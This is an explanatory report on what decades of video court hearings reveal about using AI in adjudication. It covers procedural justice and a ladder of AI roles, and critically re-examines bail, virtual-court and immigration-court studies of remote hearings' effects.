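# What Video Hearings Reveal About Using AI in Courts and Administrative Decisions

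## What are video hearings, and what roles can AI play in deciding cases?

A video hearing is a hearing in which at least one of the judge, the parties or the witnesses appears by live video instead of in the room. American courts have held them for half a century. Illinois tried a videophone for bail hearings in 1972, and in the following decade Philadelphia and Dade County, Florida, adopted closed-circuit television for arraignments, the short hearings at which accused people first answer the charges, according to The Markup's *How Fair Is Zoom Justice?*. The Covid-19 pandemic then moved many other kinds of case to video, and many are still heard remotely. In the year to August 2025, California's trial courts counted 1,195,889 civil and 550,399 criminal proceedings with at least one remote participant, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report on the Use of Remote Technology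 in Civil and Criminal Actions* (2025). The count mixes telephone with video, and some counties could supply only part of their data, but remote participation is clearly common. In England and Wales, the Lord Chancellor, David Lammy (2026), told Parliament that the government supports a "remote-first principle" for hearings other than trials.

Courts and public agencies are now also adopting AI systems that transcribe hearings, estimate risk, suggest outcomes and write drafts. A few of these systems come close to producing the decision itself. Video hearings and AI both affect adjudication, which means deciding a dispute or claim by applying rules to facts, whether in a court, a tribunal or a government agency.

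### Ways of taking part from a distance

Mediated presence means taking part in a proceeding through a technical link instead of in the same room. Its oldest common form is the custody link, in which a prisoner appears on camera from a jail or police station while the judge, the prosecutor and usually the defence lawyer share a courtroom. As Mentovich and Rabinovich Einy point out in *Online courts*, when criminal cases used video before the pandemic, typically only the defendant joined remotely.

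In a fully remote hearing, nobody is in a courtroom, and the judge appears on screen like everyone else. HMCTS, the agency that runs the courts in England and Wales, had piloted such hearings in the tax tribunal before the pandemic, according to its *Remote hearings* (2021). In a hybrid hearing, some people are in the room and others join remotely. Gascón Inchausti's *From Remote Hearings to Online Courts* cites a count of seven kinds of hybrid hearing in England alone. In a telephone hearing, participants can only hear each other. People can also join a video hearing by telephone, but they cannot see what everyone else sees.

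Gascón Inchausti calls the remote hearing a "functional equivalent" of the live one, meaning that it produces similar but not identical effects. Courts vary considerably in how often they use remote hearings. Judges in England and Wales choose the format for each hearing, and the 2025 *Remote Participation Approach* from HMCTS reports that a third of Crown Court hearings in London involved remote participation in February 2024, compared with 9% in Wales. HMCTS has no reliable data on why the rates differ. This makes the effect of video harder to measure, because the cases that judges send to video may already differ from the rest.

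All these forms differ from a decision on the papers, where nobody appears and the official reads a file. The High Court case *Daniel Brockie, R (on the application of) v The Parole Board* (2025) involved two such decisions. Brockie was back in prison after absconding while on licence. A single member of the Parole Board, which decides whether such prisoners can safely be released, read his file and refused release. Brockie had no lawyer at the time and had sent nothing in, reportedly because of poor mental health and literacy. He then had 28 days to ask for an oral hearing, and a different member refused that request, again on the papers. Many AI systems also work from files, so they are closer to this procedure than to a hearing.

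### What an oral hearing is for

The classic American answer comes from the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City allowed people who were about to lose their welfare payments to object in writing, but not to appear before the official who made the final decision. The Court held that this was not enough, because most recipients could not write effectively and had no professional help. Speaking in person also lets people adjust their argument to the points that seem to matter to the decision-maker, which they cannot do in a letter. Where the outcome depends on whether someone is telling the truth, the Court found written submissions "wholly unsatisfactory", and it required a chance to confront and question adverse witnesses. It also required an impartial decision-maker who gives reasons and identifies the evidence behind them.

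A hearing gathers and tests facts. How much it adds depends on what is in dispute. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the government argued before the US Supreme Court that such decisions depend mainly on medical evidence and seldom on credibility. The Court allowed the government to stop benefits before holding an oral hearing.

British judges have given more weight to participation, a purpose separate from accuracy. In *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013), the UK Supreme Court listed disputed facts and difficult assessments of risk among the reasons for hearing a prisoner in person. It added that a hearing also serves the prisoner's legitimate interest in taking part in a decision about his own life, where he has something useful to contribute. This interest does not depend on his chances of release. In Brockie's case, the High Court concluded that fairness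 may therefore require a hearing solely so that a prisoner can participate, even if he has no realistic prospect of release. If that is right, evidence that a new procedure leaves results unchanged does not settle whether it is fair.

A hearing also lets the public watch. Gascón Inchausti notes that the European Court of Human Rights interprets the right to a public hearing as a right to an oral hearing when a case is before a court of first and only instance, unless circumstances are exceptional. HMCTS considers the remote observation of video hearings a gain for open justice, but The Markup reports complaints from volunteer court monitors in the United States who could not get into video hearings early in the pandemic. It also describes a newspaper's website streaming live bail hearings in Florida, where judges may ask defendants about mental illness.

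### One bail hearing, step by step

Bail is the set of conditions under which an accused person is released before trial. In the United States, it is often a sum of money. According to The Markup, judges in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, spent about 30 seconds per case when they set bail over closed-circuit television. Suppose a man arrested overnight for burglary has a hearing like this.

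A lawyer needs to know before a hearing where the client lives, whether he has a job and who could vouch for him. If the two are in different places, they may have to talk over a poor line or may not talk at all. *The Impact of Video Proceedings on Fairness and Access to Justice*, a research review by Bannon and Adelstein (2020), cites a 2010 survey in which 37% of American courts that used video had no way for a lawyer and client in separate places to talk privately.

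In a video hearing, the judge sees a person appearing by video on a monitor. A close-up can exaggerate the person's features and hide their size, age and body language. Depending on how the equipment is set up, they may seem to avoid the judge's eyes when they are looking straight at the judge's image. The video in Cook County's hearings was black and white, and people with darker skin were hard to see.

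Then the prosecutor reads out his record, which includes someone else's conviction. If he were standing beside his lawyer, he could whisper a correction, but over the video link he must interrupt the whole court or let the error pass, and in 30 seconds he will probably let it pass. His answers to the judge may lose the high and low frequencies that carry emotion, because some conferencing equipment filters them out. If he starts to say something that damages his case, his lawyer cannot touch his arm to stop him. Carlos Martinez, the chief public defender in Dade County, told The Markup that his attorneys were simply shouting over their clients.

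Finally, the judge sets a bail amount and the video ends. The defendant may not understand what was decided. In 2001, Florida's Supreme Court ended an experiment with remote detention hearings for children after observing that far too many of them had to ask the public defender whether they were going home.

Each of these is a way a screen could alter the hearing. Whether it alters decisions has to be measured, and there is some evidence. Bail amounts in Cook County rose after the switch to video, and detained immigrants in the United States apply less often for permission to stay when they appear by video. Few of the steps depend on what the judge can see, and the wrong conviction, for example, would stay in the file whether a person or an AI read it.

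### Fair treatment and legitimacy

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how a decision is reached, as distinct from the fairness of its result. The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker opened the field in the 1970s with experiments on simulated disputes, in which people cared about the procedure as well as about winning, and valued control over how their own side was presented. Another psychologist, Tom Tyler, later worked out what people look for when they judge a procedure. Judges took up the idea as well, and the American Judges Association's *Procedural Fairness and Public Satisfaction* names the four components that are now usual:

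- Voice is the chance to tell one's side of the story to the person who decides.
- Neutrality means that an unbiased decision-maker applies the rules consistently and openly.
- Respect covers both ordinary courtesy and care for a person's rights.
- Trust in the authority's motives is the belief that the decision-maker sincerely wants to do right by the people in the case.

Lists vary a little. The Center for Court Innovation's *To Be Fair* (2017), a guide for practitioners, includes understanding of the process in place of trust, which is on the judges' list. It also reports that people would rather win, but accept losing more readily after fair treatment.

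That finding leads to legitimacy, a word with two senses that are easy to run together. In the empirical sense, legitimacy is people's belief that an authority is entitled to decide. Researchers can measure it by asking them. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, an article in the Albany Law Review, traces this belief most strongly to the sense that judges are trustworthy and concerned about the public, and less to voice or neutrality. (The people in question were thinking of human judges. What it would mean to trust the motives of software is unclear.)

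In the normative sense, legitimacy is whether the authority really has that entitlement, whatever people believe. A court that takes bribes but treats people courteously may be widely seen as legitimate and still have no legitimacy in this sense. *Osborn* considered both kinds of legitimacy. The judges cited research on the anger and despair of prisoners who saw the Parole Board's procedures as unfair, which is evidence about belief. They also held that a court must determine for itself whether a procedure was fair, and a survey cannot settle that question.

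### What AI can do in a case

A risk score estimates how likely people with a record similar to the defendant's are to be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Developers fit a formula to the records of past defendants, weighting items such as age, earlier convictions and missed court dates by how well they predicted one of these outcomes. The formula then combines the weighted items for a new defendant into a single number.

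A language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word fragment. They then train it further to give answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. Given a case file and an instruction, the model calculates the probability of each possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

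Systems of both kinds can take on more or less of the work. The roles form a ladder, with more of the decision passing to the machine at each rung:

1. Transcribing and summarising: the system turns speech into a written record, or a long file into a short one, and the official works from that text.
2. Scoring risk: the system supplies a number, and a judge or a rule settles what follows from it.
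3. Recommending: the system proposes an outcome, such as release on condition of weekly reporting.
4. Drafting the ruling: the system writes out an outcome with reasons, for an official to edit and sign.
5. Conducting the exchange with the parties: the system puts questions to them, takes their answers and shows them its version of their case.
6. Deciding: the system's output is the decision unless someone intervenes.

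Advisory AI gives a human decision-maker a summary, a score, a recommendation or a draft, while deciding AI makes the decision itself. Some court software does neither. The tool that Lammy announced for the Crown Courts at Preston and Isleworth is meant to give staff estimates of how long cases will take, which affects when a case is heard but not who wins it.

Real systems can occupy several rungs at once. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers disputes outside the courts, opened an AI arbitrator to two-party construction cases in which the only evidence is documents (AAA-ICDR, 2025). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the system summarises the parties' submissions, and the parties comment on whether the summaries are right. It then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises where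 necessary and issues, according to a one-page sheet from AAA-ICDR (2025). The AI's role is formally advisory, but its actual influence on the decision depends largely on how often the human changes the draft.

Quebec's courts allow AI a much smaller role. In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited cases that did not exist, a typical error of language models, which can produce a plausible but fake citation as easily as a real one. The courts responded with joint guidelines, which the Canadian lawyer Lee (2026) summarises in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*. Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written and to find information in a defined set of sources. They may not use it to assess evidence or credibility, determine the outcome or draft the reasons.

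Rules of this kind assume that people can distinguish AI that supports a decision from AI that makes it. Mentovich and Rabinovich Einy expect this distinction to fade as more proceedings move online. A judge who signs an AI's draft without reading it has already let the AI decide, even if the rules classify the system as support. The losing party may have little recourse against the judge personally. In August 2026, a court held that judicial immunity, which shields judges from lawsuits over their rulings, covered a judge who had allegedly relied wholly on AI in an order, according to Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026).

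In a video hearing, a human judge still listens, weighs the evidence and signs the result, but the judge and the person meet over a video link. An AI system can advise the judge or decide the case even when everyone is in the same room. Courts have decades of experience with video hearings and very little with AI in these roles. What does that experience tell us about whether people will accept decisions made with or by AI, whether anyone will find the errors, and whether the person who loses can do anything about it?

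## Do video hearings change bail and other court decisions?

On 1 June 1999, Cook County began hearing most of Chicago's felony bail cases over closed-circuit television, and average bail rose by about half. *Efficiency and Cost* (Diamond, Bowman and colleagues, 2010) measured the change in 645,117 bail decisions from January 1991 to December 2007. *Impact of Remote Bail Proceedings on Bail Decisions* (Hatton, 2020) reviewed the research on remote hearings and bail and found no other relevant study from the United States, so the US evidence depends heavily on whether this one is sound.

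### The Cook County study

Until late 1998, judges set bail in police "branch" courts around Chicago, where a public defender handled about a dozen bail cases a day. The county then moved these hearings to a single Central Bond Court, which heard 100 to 150 a day, and added video cameras some months later. Defendants stood in a basement room and appeared on monitors upstairs. An investigator from the public defender's office spent a few seconds with each defendant at the front of the holding pen and wrote basic details on a chart. A lawyer who had never met the client then read the chart into the record. The judge and the public gallery could see the monitors, but the prosecutor and the defence lawyer could not.

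Locke Bowman, a lawyer at the MacArthur Justice Center, sued in 2006 on behalf of everyone who went through these hearings, arguing that they violated due process and denied defendants effective counsel. He had little evidence to draw on, and in 1997 a New Hampshire court had upheld video bail hearings partly because nobody had shown that judges set higher bail by video. Bowman and Shari Diamond, a professor of law and psychology, realised that they could test this with Cook County's records, which they obtained by subpoena. On 11 December 2008 they disclosed preliminary results to the lawyers on both sides. Four days later the court dismissed the suit as moot because the county had gone back to live hearings, and no court ever ruled on whether its video hearings were constitutional. According to The Appeal's *Video Hearings*, the chief judge restored live hearings before having to give a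 deposition in the case.

The files included the date, the bail amount and the charge, but not the defendant's criminal record. Diamond and colleagues converted the amounts into 1982 dollars, so the sums judges set were larger. They left out the 6% of cases in which the judge refused bail and averaged the rest by month. This gave 204 monthly averages, 101 of them from before the switch.

They then ran an interrupted time series, which compares the trend of an outcome before and after a dated change. The regression fits one curve to the months before June 1999 and another to the months from June 1999 on, and it measures the gap between the two curves at the switch. If t is the number of months from the switch, negative before it, the first curve is:

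average bail = 33,084 + 613t + 21.87t² + 0.14t³

At the switch (t = 0), the model's estimate of average bail without video is $33,084. The second curve starts $20,958 higher. Bail in neighbouring months tends to move together, which can make a chance fluctuation look like a real change. The researchers therefore checked the errors for this pattern and corrected for it where they found it.

They report the jump as 51%. It was also permanent. Average bail had been falling by about 0.66% a month before the switch, and afterwards it was almost flat. (The article describes a steady rise after the switch. That is right for the six offences that the researchers examined separately, but for all video cases together the figure is a fall of 0.02% a month.)

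A change in the mix of cases could raise the average without any judge becoming stricter, for example if the police arrested more robbers and fewer thieves. The separate figures for six offences deal with most of this worry, because bail rose within every one of them:

| Offence | Rise in average bail | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Armed robbery | $74,699 | 58% |
| Non-residential burglary | $26,592 | 64% |
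| Aggravated battery | $73,024 | 70% |
| Possession of a stolen vehicle | $25,605 | 78% |
| Unarmed robbery | $54,227 | 86% |
| Residential burglary | $53,274 | 90% |

The article gives the range as 54% to 90%, although the lowest figure it lists is 58%. Diamond and colleagues also considered whether judges had begun to set very high bail for people they would previously have refused bail. Refusals fell by only 1% when the video hearings began, far too little to explain the jump.

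Murder, manslaughter and sexual assault cases stayed in live hearings and served as the control group. Average bail in these cases rose by 13%, which was not statistically significant.

### What the 51% is measured against

A rise of $20,958 on $33,084 is 63%, not 51%. A 51% rise requires a base of about $41,100. The researchers do not state their base in the article, but the fitted curve averages roughly $40,500 over the 101 months before video, so they probably compared the jump with average bail over that whole period. For the control group, they seem to have used the level at the switch to video, since $55,494 is 13% of $430,028.

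This affects how much of the rise could be due to video. If whatever raised bail in the live cases raised it by the same proportion in the video cases, the published figures leave a rise of about a third instead of a half (1.51 divided by 1.13 is about 1.34). Measuring both groups from the level at the switch gives rises of 63% in the video cases and 13% in the live cases, which leaves 45%. Measuring both from the earlier average gives a 17% rise in the live cases, which leaves about 30%.

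The 13% rise in bail in the live cases is very uncertain. Its standard error is $40,216, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 31%. "Not significant" here means that we cannot tell from the data whether bail rose substantially or not at all. But even if it really rose by 31%, bail in the video cases rose by a further 15% to 25%, depending on the base, so chance movement in the control group does not eliminate the effect.

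### Did the cameras cause the rise?

The best evidence that video hearings changed bail decisions is the timing. Bail jumped for all six offences when hearings switched to video, and a slow change in crime or public attitudes would not produce such a sudden increase.

Centralisation is the obvious rival explanation. It came months before video hearings began, so it does not easily account for a jump in June 1999. However, the model allowed for a break only at the switch to video, when the fitted average was already rising by $613 a month (the 613 in the equation). It had been rising since a low point in early 1998, before centralisation, though that date is approximate because cubic curves bend easily near their ends. A model that allowed for another break in late 1998 would have been a useful check.

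The control group was also less stable than it looks from the 13% figure. Bail in the live cases had been rising by about $2,000 a month, and after June 1999 it fell by about $1,600 a month. The model allows only one break, at that date, so it would place any change of direction there, and the real turning point may have come earlier or later. Even so, something changed in cases that were not heard by video. These cases were also an odd comparison group, because they made up less than 3% of felony cases and their average bail was 13 times as high.

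Hatton notes that the analysis did not control for defendants' criminal history or missed court dates, both of which can affect bail. These seem unlikely to explain the jump, because defendants' records would have had to become much worse within a few weeks, for burglars, robbers and car thieves alike. A change of judge is harder to rule out, because the analysis did not account for who was sitting. Once all the hearings took place in one courtroom, a stricter judge on the rota could have raised the average for the whole city.

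Bowman co-wrote the study and also represented the defendants whose case it supported, so a replication by someone with no stake in the lawsuit would be useful. But the records came from the court clerk, and the published figures are detailed enough for readers to check. The researchers also looked up the paper files for most of the implausibly high amounts, such as $9,000,000 for possession of a stolen vehicle, and corrected ten errors. They left out two $5,000,000 armed robbery entries from just after the switch because they could not check them, which made their estimate more conservative.

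If video hearings had raised bail, bail should have fallen after the county returned to live hearings in December 2008. The data end a year too early to show whether it did, and the county changed other parts of the procedure at the same time.

The switch to video hearings probably raised bail by between 30% and 60%. The study measured the amounts judges set, not who paid them, so it is unknown how many more people stayed in jail as a result.

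Diamond and colleagues say they cannot tell which difference between the live and video hearings, or which combination of differences, raised bail. The judge saw a poor picture of defendants who seemed to avoid eye contact, and defendants lacked contact with a lawyer. Each of these may have contributed. Defendants could not see the judge clearly either, which may have discouraged them from speaking up. Physical presence itself may also make a person more believable or harder to treat harshly. Better equipment would fix the picture and the eye contact, but it would not help when a lawyer has never met the client.

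The Appeal describes similar conditions to those in Chicago at video bail hearings in Philadelphia. Defendants had not spoken to a lawyer beforehand, and some could see and hear so little of the hearing that they mixed up "sir" and "ma'am" when addressing the judge. One man charged with a drug offence said the judge "just came up with a number" when setting his bail at $10,000.

### London's virtual courts

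England tried a similar arrangement ten years after Cook County, with better equipment and a planned evaluation. From May 2009, two magistrates' courts, which handle the first hearing in criminal cases, held some of these hearings by video while the defendant stayed at the police station. The solicitor was at the station more often than in court. Terry, Johnson and Thompson (2010), in *Virtual Court pilot Outcome evaluation*, compared 1,592 London cases from January to April 2010 with cases in the parts of London that the pilot did not affect. They excluded the earlier months, when defendants could refuse a video hearing, because those who agreed may have differed from those who refused.

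| Outcome | Virtual court | Rest of London |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty plea at first hearing | 75% | 72% |
| Immediate custody | 10% | 7% |
| Community penalty | 14% | 17% |
| Defendant had a lawyer | 54% | 68% or 72% (estimates) |
| Defendant failed to attend first hearing | 1% | 5% |

Most of this looks bad for defendants, but the comparison is weak. The difference in guilty pleas nearly disappears when the virtual court is compared with ordinary courts in the pilot area, where 74% of defendants pleaded guilty. The remaining one-point gap could easily be due to chance, since the virtual court's figure is based on 1,040 finalised cases. The pilot also excluded cases with long files or more than two defendants, and simpler cases may well produce more guilty pleas.

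The difference in custody is more worrying, since three more defendants in every hundred went straight to prison. It appeared across types of offence, so a different mix of charges does not explain it. But Terry and colleagues could not control for previous convictions, which weigh heavily in sentencing. Nearly all the virtual hearings also took place at one court, Camberwell Green, and police officers reported that local solicitors considered it strict. A comparison with in-person sentences at Camberwell Green would have separated the effect of the court from the effect of video, but the evaluation compares the virtual court's sentences only with those from the rest of London.

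The fall in legal representation is the most telling result, although the figures for ordinary courts are estimates. Legal aid in the pilot was free to everyone, without a means test, so cost cannot have been the reason. Some solicitors could not reach the police station in time, and hearings went ahead without them if the defendant agreed. Some defendants wanted to get the hearing over with and thought asking for a lawyer would delay it. In the virtual court, 41% of unrepresented defendants were sentenced at the first hearing, compared with 30% of all defendants. The unrepresented defendants may have had simpler cases, but they also had nobody to argue for a lighter sentence or suggest waiting.

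The pilot moved hearings to video and also changed how they were scheduled. Most hearings took place on the day of the charge, in fixed 15-minute slots, and some magistrates worried about "hasty justice". For people on bail, the average wait for a first hearing fell from more than 11 days to 17 hours. The shorter wait probably explains much of the fall in missed hearings, because people are unlikely to forget a hearing on the same or the next day.

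### Evidence from the pandemic

During the pandemic, courts heard many more kinds of cases by video. The pandemic also disrupted courts in so many other ways that the effect of video is hard to isolate.

*Judging at a Distance* (Hemrajani and Hobert 2026) examined how judges handled traffic tickets, using all the cases heard in 2020 at three courthouses in Pulaski County, Arkansas. Courts were less likely to dismiss charges when the hearing took place by video. The disadvantage shrank when the litigants all used the same technology, according to a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. That result suggests that at least part of the harm came from unequal equipment or access rather than from video itself. Traffic tickets are very different from felony bail, but the finding fits the Chicago arrangement, in which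 only the defendant appeared on a screen.

In California, by contrast, remote hearings were associated with fewer convictions and, for minor crimes, less jail, according to a 2023 report by PPIC, a policy research institute. PPIC used differences in when, and for how long, the state's 58 county courts adopted remote hearings in 2020. When a county had a remote-hearing policy in force, an arrest was 1.5 percentage points less likely to lead to a conviction within 180 days. That is a drop of roughly a tenth, since about 13% of arrests that year led to a conviction within that time.

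People convicted of misdemeanours, the less serious class of crimes, were 2.1 percentage points less likely to go to jail. Probation and purely financial penalties each became one percentage point more common. For felonies, about 1.5% of sentences shifted from state prison to jail. This result was at the edge of statistical significance and came mainly from Black defendants. Their share of prison sentences fell from 26.6% to 22.8%.

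Nobody recorded which of these hearings were remote, so Harris's *Pandemic Policymaking and Changed Outcomes in Criminal Courts Technical Appendices* compares arrests by whether the county had a remote-hearing policy on that day, even if the policy covered only some kinds of hearing. The model controls for stable differences between counties, anything that affected the whole state in a given month, the charge, the defendant's record and other pandemic policies. Because some hearings under a remote policy took place in person and some hearings without one were remote, Harris argues that the estimates understate the true effect.

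That argument works only if nothing else changed when a county switched to remote hearings, and something very likely did. Judges often cited local infection rates when they adopted these policies. A local outbreak could close courtrooms, slow down cases and make judges reluctant to send people to a crowded jail, whether or not anyone appeared by video. Harris replies that any other cause would have had to vary between counties in the same way as the policies did, but local outbreaks might have done so.

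The 180-day limit is another difficulty, because a conviction on day 200 counts as no conviction. The courts had built up a backlog of about 55,000 cases that would normally have finished within six months, so some of the apparent leniency may be delay. It is also unclear whether video affected sentencing directly, because sentencing was remote less often than the first hearing. In a survey of the courts, 62% of those that answered the relevant questions said they held fewer than half of their felony sentencing hearings remotely. The study did not look at bail amounts. From mid-April to 20 June 2020, California set bail at zero for most lesser charges, and some counties continued to do so afterwards.

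In England and Wales, a later, larger Ministry of Justice study found that remote hearings had almost no effect on pleas or verdicts in the Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases. *The impact of remote hearings on the Crown Court* (Briscoe, Rose and Pehkonen, 2023) used data from January 2020 to March 2022 and matched cases that had a remote plea hearing with similar cases in which every plea hearing was in person. In both groups, about 52% of defendants pleaded guilty at or before the plea hearing, and about 12% pleaded not guilty. Later guilty pleas were slightly more common after remote hearings, at 24.1% against 22.8%. Among defendants who pleaded not guilty, the researchers found no significant difference in convictions or acquittals.

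This study is better evidence on pleas than the London pilot because it matched cases on many recorded features. Briscoe and colleagues acknowledge that the matching could not capture everything that leads a judge to choose a remote hearing. A greater problem is that they counted a hearing as remote if at least one participant joined by video or telephone, so a barrister phoning in counts the same as a defendant appearing by video from prison. Transform Justice, a charity that has campaigned against video hearings, fairly objected that the study therefore does not show whether putting the defendant on video affects the outcome. The researchers also relied on hearing schedules instead of records of who actually appeared remotely. Schedules can be wrong about this, and such errors tend to hide real differences. The outcomes they compared did not include prison sentences, so the pilot's higher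 custody rate remains unexplained.

### Why the results point in different directions

Some of the findings only seem to conflict, because the studies measured different decisions. A judge who sets bail in 30 seconds has wide discretion and very little information. If the image is too poor to add anything, the judge has only the charge and the record, which is much the same information as a risk score uses. A plea in the Crown Court depends more on the strength of the evidence and on the sentence discount, which can reach a third for an early guilty plea. Both are the same whether or not the hearing is remote. Video could therefore raise bail considerably without changing pleas.

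The effect of video also depends on where the defendant would otherwise be. The defendants in Chicago's basement were already in custody a few steps from the holding pens, so video saved them nothing. Defendants who are not in custody can join from home instead of missing work or failing to appear, and a judicial working group in California credited remote access with lower failure-to-appear rates. Video might also help people in custody if it brought them before a judge sooner. NIJ, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, has supported a project on whether video release hearings could reduce jail crowding in this way. Cook County defendants gained no such advantage because they already had a hearing within about a day of arrest.

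It also matters who appears by video. In Chicago, only the defendant was remote. The same is usually true for detained immigrants, who fare worse by video. During the pandemic, lawyers and judges were often remote as well. The Arkansas result suggests that having everyone appear by video removes some of the disadvantage, though traffic courts in a single county are weak evidence for a general rule. If the pattern does hold more widely, it would help explain why earlier video hearings for people in custody look worse for defendants than those from 2020.

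The best-supported explanation is that most of Chicago's defendants lacked a prepared lawyer. Diamond and colleagues describe an experiment by Douglas Colbert, Ray Paternoster and Shawn Bushway on bail review hearings in which all the defendants appeared by two-way video. The researchers randomly assigned lawyers to some defendants, who were then more likely to have their bail reduced and to go free on a promise to return. Since everyone was on video, the lawyers made the difference, either through the information they had gathered or simply by arguing the case. The experiment shows that a video hearing can go much better for a defendant with a prepared lawyer, but it cannot show that video is harmless, because no defendant appeared in person.

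According to Chicago Appleseed's *Regulating Remote Courts*, Illinois's Pretrial Fairness Act requires that lawyers and clients can talk privately over video. Counties that use video for first appearances and detention hearings must also plan a return to in-person hearings.

In the London pilot, whether defendants had a lawyer seems to have depended partly on local practice. Two police stations sent similar numbers of cases to the virtual court, 194 and 170, through the same kind of video link and under the same legal aid rules. Yet 74% of defendants had a lawyer at one station and 41% at the other. The cases may have differed, but stations also varied in how willing solicitors were to attend and how much the police helped defendants reach one.

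## Do people defend themselves less over video?

Higher bail over video could mean that judges became harsher, or that defendants and their lawyers asked for less. The Cook County records can't show which, because they list what judges ordered but not what anyone requested. US immigration court records include both. *Remote Adjudication in Immigration* (Eagly, 2015) used them to compare detained immigrants who appeared by video with those who appeared in person. Judges ordered deportation more often in the video cases, but they granted applications to stay at statistically similar rates. The main difference was that fewer of the immigrants on video applied.

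### How a deportation case works

An American deportation case has two stages. In the first, an immigration judge decides whether the government has a valid ground for deporting the person. Judges ended only 2% of detained people's cases at this stage between 2007 and 2012. If the judge finds the ground valid, the judge orders deportation unless the person asks for a different outcome.

A person can ask for relief, which is permission to stay in the country. The best-known kind is asylum, for people who fear persecution at home. A person can also ask for voluntary departure, which means leaving at their own expense but avoiding some of the bars on returning that follow a deportation order. In Eagly's national sample, 9.6% of people whose cases reached the threshold of the second stage applied for relief, and another 24.7% sought only voluntary departure. The remaining people, about two thirds,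 asked for neither.

The government does not pay for a lawyer in these cases. *Detained Immigration Courts* (Eagly and Shafer, 2024) reports that since 1983, only 16% of detained immigrants have found a lawyer and 93% have been deported.

The video cases used custody links, with only the detainee on screen and the interpreter usually in the courtroom with everyone else.

### What Eagly compared

The data came from the immigration courts' own database. Eagly selected cases that judges decided in fiscal years 2011 and 2012 in which an adult was detained throughout. She left out cases that the two sides settled in writing, cases in which the person failed to appear, and cases that mixed video with in-person hearings. This gave a national sample of 153,835 cases before 266 judges, with about a quarter of the cases heard by video.

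Courts varied greatly in their use of video. Newark used it for almost all detainees and San Francisco for almost none, so a national comparison of video and in-person cases partly reflects differences between cities. Eagly therefore built a second sample from the eight courts that had decided at least 1,000 cases by video and at least 1,000 in person. Four of these courts were in Texas, two in California, and one each in Louisiana and Pennsylvania. The sample had 59,525 cases, 42% of them by video.

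| | National, in person | National, video | Eight courts, in person | Eight courts, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a lawyer | 18% | 15% | 16% | 11% |
| Applied for relief | 10% | 7% | 8% | 5% |
| Sought only voluntary departure | 25% | 24% | 25% | 19% |
| Won relief, of those who applied | 40% | 40% | 44% | 39% |
| Ordered deported | 80% | 83% | 83% | 88% |

She then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome differ between two groups when other recorded factors are equal. The model controlled for the judge, the year, the type of charge, the person's region of origin and, except when it was the outcome, whether they had a lawyer. In the eight courts, it predicts that 8.6% of people would apply for relief if heard in person and 4.5% if heard by video. The corresponding figures are 15.0% and 11.2% for finding a lawyer, and 24.8% and 23.5% for seeking only voluntary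 departure.

In the study's best-known figures, people who appeared in person were 90% more likely than those who appeared by video to apply for relief, 35% more likely to obtain a lawyer and 6% more likely to seek only voluntary departure. The 90% is a large relative difference in a small number, about four people in every hundred. The differences in relief applications and lawyers are somewhat smaller in the national sample. The difference in voluntary departure disappears there, so it is weak evidence.

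The 90% figure may understate the difference in applications, because the model compares people with lawyers to other people with lawyers. If video also makes it harder to find a lawyer, the comparison misses people who lose their chance to apply as a result. The odds of applying for relief were almost 11 times as high for people who had a lawyer. This is partly because lawyers take on people who have a claim to make, but that can't explain why lawyers also helped in the Baltimore bail experiment by Colbert, Paternoster and Bushway, which assigned them at random.

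### How fewer applications lead to more deportations

People can get worse results over video even if judges are no harsher. Suppose 1,000 people have hearings in person and 1,000 similar people have them by video. In person, 40% apply to stay, compared with 21% by video. If judges grant half of the applications in both settings, 200 people win permission to stay in person and 105 by video.

- In person, 400 people apply and 200 win, which is 20% of the whole group.
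- By video, 210 people apply and 105 win, which is 10.5%.

The share of people allowed to stay is the share who apply multiplied by the share of applicants who succeed. In the example, video lowers only the share who apply, but this reduces the chance of being allowed to stay by almost half.

If people applied at the rates Eagly's model predicts and 40% of applications succeeded, about 3.4% of people with in-person hearings would win permission to stay in the country, compared with 1.8% of people with video hearings. That gap of 1.6 percentage points is much smaller than the five-point gap in deportation orders in the same courts. Voluntary departure accounts for most of the remaining difference, and those people also have to leave. More than 90% of the people in both samples were either deported or left voluntarily. Even so, the courts completed 25,955 detained cases entirely by video in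 2012. If video caused the whole 1.6-point gap, roughly 300 to 400 people would have failed to win permission to stay that year because of it.

A court that checked only whether its judges decide alike in video and in-person hearings would find little wrong, because claims that people don't make over video leave no decisions to compare. A court that tested an AI system only on the cases the system decided would also miss the claims that people never made.

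Fewer claims can make a court look more efficient. In the national sample, video cases took an average of 17 days from the first hearing to the last, compared with 29 days in person, and 8% included a trial, compared with 14% in person. Good scheduling may explain some of the speed, since video cases were also quicker among people who did apply for relief. But cases also finish sooner when people give up, and an agency that rewards its judges for speed would count that as efficiency too.

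### Were the judges really no harsher?

"Statistically similar" is a weaker finding than "the same". In the eight courts, judges granted 44% of applications for relief in person and 39% by video, a significant difference. Eagly reports that the difference was no longer significant once the model controlled for other factors, but the controls mostly made the estimate less certain and barely changed its size. The odds of winning were about 1.23 times as high in person as by video before the controls and 1.21 times as high after them.

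Its standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.86 to 1.70. The data are therefore consistent with a slight advantage for people on video, no difference, or a considerable advantage for people in the room. The national sample is more reassuring. Success rates there were identical before controls, and after controls the odds of success were 1.13 times as high in person, which was also not statistically significant.

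Equal success rates could also hide harsher treatment of people who appear by video. If only those with strong claims apply by video, they should win more often than in-person applicants, and they did not. Eagly acknowledges this possibility, but she found that even lawyers who intensely disliked video could not name a case they had lost because of it. One said that a client with a decent case would probably still win. However, these lawyers had no way of knowing about cases that were never brought.

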